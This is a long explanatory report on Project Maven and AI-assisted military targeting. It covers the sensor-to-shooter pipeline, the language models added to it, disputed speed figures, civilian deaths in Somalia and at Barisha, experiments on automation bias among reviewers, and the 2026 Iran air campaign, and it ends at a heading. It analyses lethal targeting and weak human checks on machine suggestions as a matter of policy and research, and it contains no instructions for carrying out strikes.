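The United States began building its own targeting software because its analysts had more video than they could watch. Drones filmed Iraq and Afghanistan around the clock, and analysts never reviewed some of the footage. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team to apply AI to the problem. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran the effort, which became known as Project Maven. General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the team, said that analysts were spending 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks and that hiring more of them was the last thing he wanted.

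### From drone video to a targeting platform

Maven's first programs used computer vision, which learns to recognise objects in images from examples that people have labelled. The reference entry *Project Maven* puts the first training set at 150,000 labelled images by December 2017. That month the software reached American forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia.

Project Maven often failed. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who published a history of the project in 2026, found that the first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in unfamiliar terrain and at times less than 10 per cent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States gave Ukrainian forces a basic version, which had trouble with snow, thick foliage and decoys.

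Google, an early contractor, left in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir, a data company that works for intelligence agencies, took its place and built the Maven Smart System. This platform combines the detections with other intelligence and helps officers act on them, and it is what most people now mean by "Maven".

The army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, did much to shape Project Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers practised the whole kill chain, from simulations to live rounds fired at practice targets. Developers worked alongside them and revised the software every 90 days. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, the developers improved it. The corps commander, General Erik Kurilla, judged the project by how efficiently it handled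 targets. He later took charge of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the Maven Smart System a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. The system had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and perhaps 80,000 a year later, according to an estimate in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Some of them use it for work other than targeting. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that by September 2026 it was also handling data on supplies, readiness and budgets.

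### How a detection becomes a target

Like Igloo White in Vietnam, Maven is a sensor-to-shooter pipeline, but it draws on far more kinds of evidence. Central Command's version took in 179 data feeds in 2024, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. In a step known as fusion, the software matches reports from different feeds when they seem to concern the same thing. The Economist gives the example of an Iranian who writes on the messaging app Telegram that a missile launcher has just passed his house. Maven can compare the message with satellite data on emissions from Iranian military radios. Together, these two weak clues may be enough to send a drone to look.

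Maven would handle the radar truck hidden in a wood, from the invented example at the start, roughly as follows. A computer-vision model finds the truck in a drone's video and draws a yellow box around it. An operator checks the label, and with three clicks turns the point on the map into a formal detection and sends it into the targeting process. The truck then appears on a board with a column for each stage, and moves from left to right as people deal with it, like a task in office project software. Maven lists the aircraft and missiles that could hit the truck and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer picks one and, depending on his role, either sends the choice to a superior for approval or orders the strike. Sensors record the result, and analysts store their damage assessment in the same system.

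Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to do this work on eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. People still approve the targets, except in extreme cases, such as when air defences must stop many incoming missiles at once.

Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that after a strike the system can review the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. This is useful if, for example, a targeted radar truck is still transmitting. But the results can also feed automatically into target development without anyone revisiting the objectives. Ranking has a related limit. Because it compares targets only with one another, one always comes first, even if none is worth striking.

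### What the language models add

In late 2024 Palantir added Claude to Maven. Claude is a large language model, trained on enormous amounts of text by the AI company Anthropic. Analysts could now ask Maven questions in ordinary language and have it summarise documents or help write one-page reports for their superiors. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced much of Maven's computer vision, told Manson that language models could also find patterns in thousands of detections over time, help interpret the enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

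Sources disagree on how close this comes to choosing targets. Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* argues that neither Claude nor any other language model in Maven detects targets, fuses sensor data or matches weapons to targets. The Economist agrees that Claude does not identify objects in images. But Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of things such as radar stations or senior officers and rank them by strategic importance. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, people familiar with the Pentagon's work told the BBC that Claude and other models helped identify potential targets.

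Some of this disagreement may come from the word "identify". Suppose computer vision has found 3,000 vehicles. A language model might then find that 40 of them always move together at night and flag them as a possible missile unit. It would have influenced which vehicles an analyst nominated without detecting any of them. Baker is probably right about detection, but his claim that the language model was never what mattered is harder to accept if these models made targeting five times faster, as an NGA official told Manson.

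The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal in February 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Maven had moved to other models months earlier. He told reporters that users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In October, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that models from Google and Nvidia were also among the replacements and that the change had not affected operations, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026).

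The BBC's sources said the Pentagon was still using Claude for research and intelligence, and to support operations against Iran, a week before it confirmed that it had stopped. The Pentagon had overrun its own six-month deadline. Michael said that fitting a new language model into classified systems took a lot of work, though Baker had thought that swapping one model for another was often a simple change of settings.

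### Competing claims about speed

The best-known evidence of Maven's speed comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Her study draws on interviews with people involved in the project and a visit to one exercise. Soldiers in an exercise fire at practice targets with no families living nearby, so the comparison tests the software's handling of data better than it tests the harder work of finding out who is in a building. The 2003 operation is also a questionable standard, because none of its 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders killed the intended person, although many officers consider the operation the most efficient in American history.

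Other people have put the saving in labour much lower or much higher:

| Who made the claim | Older method | With the software | Labour per target falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on Maven, citing a classified study | Staff to plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war | One-tenth of the staff | 10 |
| Probasco, on Scarlet Dragon | More than 2,000 people | About 20 people | 100 |
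| Sankar, October 2026 | 50 people for two weeks, for 1,000 strikes | One person for four hours | About 1,000 |
| Sankar, in an earlier interview | 50 to 100 people for six months, for 1,000 targets | One person for two weeks, for 2,000 targets | 1,300 to 2,600 |

Sankar's earlier remarks come from a clip that Democracy Now! broadcast. The factors for his two claims assume everyone worked the same hours each week. In his earlier account, the old method took at least 13 times as much labour as in his later account. He may have been describing two different jobs, such as building a whole target bank and scheduling one day's strikes, but he also works for the company that sells the software.

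Manson's figures come from NGA officials. American forces could handle fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, about 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with the addition of language models. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, presents these as targets hit. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes them as targets the system could process, which fits the war in Iran better. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets there on the first day, but after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to Newsmax. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the first day's pace was not necessarily due to AI.

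The supply of aircraft, bombs and worthwhile targets still limits how much a force can strike. If officers really processed 5,000 targets a day and struck 500, they would have to dismiss the other 4,500 or leave them on the list. Their force, like Israel's in Gaza, would never run short of things to bomb.

### How long each reviewer has

The time available to check a target depends on the size of the team as well as the speed of the software. If *R* reviewers each work for *S* seconds and must deal with *N* targets, the average time for each target is:

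*t* = *R* × *S* / *N*

Army leaders wanted Maven to help soldiers make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If the 20 people of the Scarlet Dragon cell split these decisions evenly, each person has 72 seconds per decision (20 × 3,600 / 1,000), and the team must finish one every 3.6 seconds. In 2025 the director of the NGA, Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that Maven could already work at this rate, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

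The daily figures from Manson's sources leave more time. The table assumes that 20 reviewers work 12 hours a day, take no breaks and do nothing else:

| Rate | Average time for each target |
|---|---|
| 100 a day | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | About 14 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | About 3 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 72 seconds |

These times assume that only one person looks at each target. If an analyst, a weapons planner, a lawyer and a commander all had to look at it, with five of the 20 people in each job, each person would have 18 seconds per target at the fastest rate. The Israeli officer B. spent about that long on each name from Lavender.

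An average can also make the review look more hurried than it is. If 800 of the 1,000 targets are obviously unsuitable and an officer can dismiss each in ten seconds, more than five minutes remain for each of the other 200. Analysts may have vetted many planned targets weeks earlier, in which case the officer only has to confirm that nothing has changed.

More reviewers would also help. Reviewing 1,000 targets an hour for ten minutes each would take 167 people, less than a tenth of the staff who worked on targeting in 2003. The army could therefore have used some of the staff time Maven saved to review targets more carefully and still had a much smaller team. In the exercises, it instead tried to find out how few people could do the job.

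Manson interviewed an army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had picked them. His experience suggests that a small team can end up approving targets with little scrutiny. This is one soldier's account, and it does not establish how many of those targets were wrong.

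### The car at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) links this detection, which Manson's book first revealed, to a survivor's account. Barakat, a farm worker, told the American broadcaster NPR that two friends were driving him home from an olive press when helicopters fired on them. Both friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

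If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly marked a vehicle, but it could not show that the men inside were going home from work. Without Maven, the Americans might never have noticed the car. Better detection protects civilians only if people can also find out what they have detected, and a commander has little time to do that during a raid.

Nobody outside the military can check how often this happens, and the military may not know either. In February 2024 American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and one strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that computer vision had helped find the targets. When Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson said there was no indication anyone had used AI, then said there was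 "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Without a record of which strikes relied on Maven, the military cannot compare error rates between those strikes and others.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Namir Shabibi tried a rougher comparison in November 2026, using Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia. Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017, as Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) recounts from Manson's reporting. Bot Mutiny's summary gives his figures for the two years on either side:

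| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the rate is uncertain because only roughly 9 of the earlier strikes and 31 or more of the later ones harmed civilians. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in four.

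Other things changed besides Maven. Shortly before it arrived, President Donald Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The new rules were looser and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations in four countries that linked civilian casualties to such rules, although the investigation also relied on Airwars' data.

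The campaign was also expanding for political reasons. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 in Trump's first four. Maven may have contributed by finding more things to strike, which was one of its purposes. But a president who wanted more strikes and loosened the rules would probably have got them without Maven. Isolating Maven's effect would require comparing strikes made with and without it under the same rules, and the Pentagon does not publish the information needed to do that. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. He concludes more firmly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

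The Economist claims, without giving figures, that modern targeting systems kill fewer civilians per strike, and Palantir calls its technology critical to protecting civilians. Both claims could be true of Maven in 2026 even if the Somali figures are bad, because the 2017 software was crude. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American wars. But even if each strike kills fewer civilians, total deaths can rise if there are more strikes. If the number of strikes rises tenfold, deaths per strike must fall by 90 per cent to keep the total the same.

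### Whether the software removes judgement or makes room for it

Baker's main objection to Maven is about who gets to question a target. He argues that written rules never fit every case, so any organisation that relies on them needs people to interpret them and notice when a category no longer applies. The organisation cannot openly admit this, because its authority depends on appearing to follow the rules. People therefore interpret the rules quietly in meetings, briefings and arguments, which look like wasted time to anyone trying to speed up the process.

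Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, dislikes meetings and weekly reports, and has cited bee swarms as a model because scouts get their information to the hive without either. Baker replies that Karp has encoded bureaucracy rather than removing it. The stages of targeting and the rules of engagement remain as columns on the board, but many of the people who used to interpret them are gone. The resulting bureaucracy "runs exactly as written" and fails in cases the rules did not foresee.

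The British officers in the 2003 operations centre, who stopped several strikes from going ahead too quickly, are good evidence for the value of such people. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports Baker's argument less well, because three meetings about the target did not expose the mistake. Baker's claim that disagreements about targeting stopped with Scarlet Dragon also goes beyond the published evidence. In Probasco's account, the system still sends strike requests up the chain of command, and no one has published how many of those requests officers refused.

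The officers who built Maven see the work it replaced as mostly clerical, so in their view it gives people more time to think. Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Copying coordinates from one screen to another involves no interpretation and may introduce typing errors. An officer told The Economist that the software tends to be better than a harried analyst at recognising civilian objects.

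Cukor's percentages show when that would be true. Suppose an analyst used to spend 100 minutes on a target, 97 collecting data and 3 thinking, and software now does all the collecting instantly. If the number of targets rises tenfold, the analyst has ten minutes to think about each one, about three times as long as before. If it rises 33-fold, he has the same three minutes as before, and any larger rise leaves him less. The NGA's figures, from under 100 targets a day to 5,000, amount to a rise of more than 50-fold, which would leave the same staff less than two minutes for each target.

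The percentages are rough estimates, and staff numbers have also changed. But the calculation suggests that each side could be right at a different targeting speed, and that commanders determine which one is right by deciding how many targets a day they want and how many people will check them.

According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir has added AI agents to check a step in the targeting process that the company does not run itself. Like human reviewers, these agents will be most useful if they can draw on separate evidence.

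## What experiments show about people who check machine suggestions

Armed forces that use targeting software point out that a person still approves the strikes. This is a safeguard only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how well people notice such errors, first in aviation and later in medicine. They have recently begun to test cadets and serving military personnel.

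Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It can cause what psychologists call errors of commission, such as approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher that the software failed to flag. People with algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, reject a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement. This can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

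### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take part in an experiment, and 236 completed it. The researchers compared these 236 with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. Like the cadets, these people had attended university and were in their late teens or twenties.

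Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, the last five of which were harder. In most test rounds they gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and they randomized whether the advice was right.

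| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice from an AI | 6.5 per cent | 12.1 per cent |
| Changed answer after advice from a human | 6.1 per cent | 11.1 per cent |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5 per cent | 11.7 per cent |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6 per cent | 11.4 per cent |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
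| Rejected correct AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |

The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, at 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but the cadets switched much less often than the public in both sets of figures. Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst.

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. In rounds where the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it and the public 18.2 per cent, according to the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI.

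The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of the easier rounds with AI advice. But they report 516 rounds for the cadets, which is close to the expected total for all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524, since four of the nine possible treatments were AI advice). The 44 per cent therefore probably includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. If so, the experiment is weak evidence on algorithm aversion, though it is good evidence on automation bias.

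Cadets followed an adviser described as extensively tested almost twice as often as one described as still in testing, although the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were relying on a description that was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice. An officer who relies on an out-of-date accuracy figure could make the same mistake.

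### Whether knowledge of AI helps

The 702 members of the public came from a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The researchers scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. People with the lowest scores switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat higher scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

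If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more credulous than no introduction. But they measured how often people switched answers, whether the advice was right or wrong, and switching to a correct answer is a good use of advice. The results for the top of the knowledge scale also rest on only 25 participants, who answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

The 2026 study improves on this by separating wrong advice from right advice and by testing future officers. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did. They were more positive about its benefits but more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. However, once the researchers controlled for whether participants were at West Point, neither background in AI, trust in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice.

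The cadets made fewer of these errors, but the reason is less certain. Military training may have helped, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to it. West Point selects its students, more of the cadets were men, and they took the test three years after the public, when chatbots had become common.

### How many errors get through

Error rates vary widely between experiments, and much seems to depend on how easily people can check the suggestion. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 558 people through simulated drone strikes. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to recall which symbol had appeared with one of the images. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed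 their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second.

These people had only an uncertain memory to check the robot's suggestion against, while participants in the easier West Point rounds could work out the answer from the visible features. The researchers stress that their task does not model real military procedure.

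A more realistic test comes from the US Navy's health research centre. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 trained active-duty personnel searched sonar scans of the seabed for threats in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three sessions, software circled possible targets for them to accept or reject. They accepted 21 to 27 per cent of the false cues and rejected 17 to 22 per cent of the correct ones. When rested, they found about 79 per cent of the targets with or without the software.

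Tiredness did not reduce the number of targets participants found, but it made them more confident in their false alarms. No participants worked without the software when tired, so the experiment cannot show whether the software prevented a decline.

Experts in other fields often do better. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but it also led them to abandon correct judgements for wrong ones at a rate of about 7 per cent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) also found weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own work. Many experiments that found a strong bias used online workers, who had little reason to check carefully.

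Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who accepted wrong suggestions as often as the cadets did would let 8 through, and those who accepted them as often as the sonar operators did would let through up to 27. Either result would be far better than having no check. But reviewers as unsure as the people in the drone simulation could let through more than half of the wrong targets.

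Approving a strike also means judging how much harm to civilians is acceptable, and advice can change that judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with a robot or human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds because the researchers asked again.

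### Haste and long queues

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3 per cent of the time. They changed their answers in 17.7 per cent of trials after seeing the faces for 2 seconds and in 14.8 per cent after 10 seconds.

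When the system was wrong, its advice reduced the number of correct answers by 44 per cent after two seconds and 31 per cent after ten. The difference between the two speeds could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each. The effect of confidence was clearer. People who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those who had felt certain. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make their experts accept bad advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

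These experiments varied the time allowed for each case, but not the number of cases waiting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. The army targeter who found himself clicking "accept" in Maven described something similar, but neither his account nor that argument is a controlled test. The experiments also did not test the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer reported, and Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

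Better software may also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers catch nine in ten of its errors, leaving mistakes in 1 per cent of cases. If the system's error rate falls to 2 per cent but reviewers check less carefully and catch only half the errors, mistakes still remain in 1 per cent of cases.

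### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a crew operating the Patriot, an American air defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. In early April another Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, as MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts.

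The system had mistaken the Tornado for an enemy missile, and the crew operating it had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) reported that a British board of inquiry found several causes, including classification criteria that were too wide and a failure of the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The American investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

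The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the system had apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. This fits the Laboratory's figure, since the two friendly aircraft bring the total to 11 targets, and two out of 11 is 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, also investigated. Its task force called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

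Automation bias is at most part of the explanation. The crew believed a wrong label, but their procedures allowed them to fire on the basis of it, and Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues argue that when procedures require people to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault rather than the operator's psychology. Training crews to be more sceptical would have helped only if their commanders had also allowed them to hold fire and given them a practical way to do so.

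### What the experiments leave out

The West Point exercise took a median of 12 minutes. Nobody died when a participant made a mistake, and no commander demanded more targets or judged participants by how many they approved. Real danger might make reviewers more careful, or it might make them defer to the machine because they are frightened and short of time. The study tested only errors of commission, so it cannot show how often cadets would miss something the software failed to flag.

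In the easier aircraft rounds, the participant could find the right answer in the picture. The officials who reviewed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target could not catch the mistake by checking their databases, because the databases repeated it. An experiment on attention cannot measure how often the sources used for checking repeat the original mistake.

The experiments also gave participants no opportunity for strategic review. A cadet could vet perfectly by identifying all ten aircraft correctly, without considering whether shooting at any of them would help to win the war. None of the experiments tested whether people who check individual targets ever question the whole list.

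### Which changes improve checking

Asking people to decide for themselves before they see the machine's advice can reduce over-reliance on it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three measures of this general kind failed to reduce bias in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

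Participants in the West Point, drone and face-matching experiments also decided before seeing the machine's suggestion, and many still gave up correct answers after seeing it. An officer who sees the software's label before looking at the vehicle has no earlier judgment of his own to compare it with, so he may do worse than they did.

Explanations can make people more willing to accept a machine's wrong suggestion. In five studies with 731 participants, also cited by *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easier than doing the task unaided. A reviewer told only that a building "resembles a command post" has little to check, and would have more if given the date and source of each piece of evidence.

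Making errors easier to correct should also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to fix errors when doing so took extra work. If software requires a written reason to reject a target but only one click to accept it, the design encourages reviewers to accept targets.

These results do not show how many targeting errors each change would prevent. Some of the evidence for deciding first comes from a study of healthy meal planning that Holbrook and colleagues cite. The West Point experiment compared two groups who used the same design, so the gap between them does not show what a better design would achieve.

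The face-matching study suggests that adding a human reviewer can lower accuracy. With the system's help, participants' accuracy rose from 65 to 79 per cent, but the system alone would have scored 92 per cent. Participants missed some of its errors and overruled some of its correct answers. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which people and algorithms judged the faces separately. Combining their answers statistically gave better results than either alone. This suggests that a second reviewer should judge the evidence before seeing the first reviewer's decision.

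A military could test its own reviewers by inserting known errors into the queue during exercises such as Scarlet Dragon. It could then vary the number of targets per hour to find the pace at which reviewers stop catching the errors.

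## The 2026 air war on Iran: targets struck and results achieved

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Their campaign is the largest test so far of whether producing targets quickly serves a strategy, which the experiments on reviewers did not cover. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, lasted 38 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. American forces resumed bombing in July, and in early December the United States and Iran still had no agreement to end the war.

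### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign, published a running total of the targets it had struck. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported the totals for the first three days. Later totals appear in ARY News' *US CENTCOM claims over 5,000 targets hit in Iran* (2026), CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), a March report in The Jerusalem Post, Kurdistan24's *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One Month of Iran Campaign* (2026) and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

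| Point in the campaign | American total | Rough daily average since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 900 | 900 |
| 72 hours | 1,700 | 400 |
| 10 days | More than 5,000 | 470 |
| 13 days (12 March) | About 6,000 | 330 |
| 25 March | 10,000 | 310 |
| 1 April | More than 12,300 | 330 |
| 6 April | More than 13,000 | 140 |

At this pace the total passed 3,000 after about six days. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a higher first-day figure of more than 1,000. CENTCOM's totals for late March suggest a rate near the lower end of the 300 to 500 a day that Newsmax reported. The drop in the last row may partly reflect rounding, but it coincides with reports that good targets were running out.

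The final total was still "more than 13,000" targets when Caine summed up the campaign on 8 April. According to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), he said 4,000 of these were dynamic targets, which crews attacked as they appeared. The other 9,000 or so presumably came from prepared lists.

Targets, strikes and munitions are different counts. If two aircraft each drop two bombs on one radar station, a spokesman can report one target, two strikes or four munitions. Armed forces have no common rule about which number to publish, or about whether a base with ten bunkers is one target or ten. Even figures from the same government can be hard to reconcile. CENTCOM reported 13,000 combat flights by 1 April, but the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) gave just over 10,200 sorties for the whole campaign. The White House also broke down the targets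 by type, but its seven categories cover about 7,500 targets and leave out the other 5,500.

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compared the first days of the campaign with earlier ones. CENTCOM announced more than 2,000 targets in four days. Israel announced 500 on the first day and only partial figures after that, so Airwars assumed Israel kept up the same rate.

| Campaign | Targets announced | Period | Average per day |
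|---|---|---|---|
| Iran 2026, United States and Israel | About 4,000 | First 4 days | 1,000 |
| Gaza 2023, Israel | 11,000 | First 23 days | 478 |
| Lebanon 2024, Israel | 12,500 | About 2 months | About 200 |
| Iran 2025, Israel | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| Yemen 2025, United States | More than 1,000 | 52 days | 19 |
| Iraq and Syria 2014–15, US-led coalition | Just over 3,000 | First 6 months | 17 |

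The US and Israeli air forces set the record together, each hitting about 500 targets a day. That was close to Israel's rate in Gaza. Israel had struck 1,600 targets in Lebanon on a single day in September 2024, more than the two allies announced for their first day in Iran, but it could not sustain that rate. The change was much greater for the United States, whose forces had averaged fewer than 20 targets a day in Yemen the year before.

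### Two stocks of targets

The American targets came from CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. According to The Economist, the commander there prepares options for different scenarios, such as bombing nuclear sites or toppling the Iranian government. His intelligence staff supply a database of thousands of possible targets. Strategy staff write a war plan, and operations staff break it down into orders, usually working two days ahead. Each option has its own aim, but all of them draw on the same database, so the same command post could appear in a plan to protect shipping or in a plan to overthrow the government.

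Israeli planners brought to the joint preparations a target bank that listed thousands of Iranian targets and the munitions needed for each. The bank, which astonished the Americans, covered leaders' offices and homes, military and militia bases, missile launchers, factories and civilian infrastructure. Israel had struck only about 900 targets in its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025, so a bank of this size meant it had prepared for a far longer or wider campaign.

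A European general told The Economist that Israel let its software generate targets with more autonomy than his own superiors would have given him. But he also said that his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped to reach 3,000.

### How the aims changed

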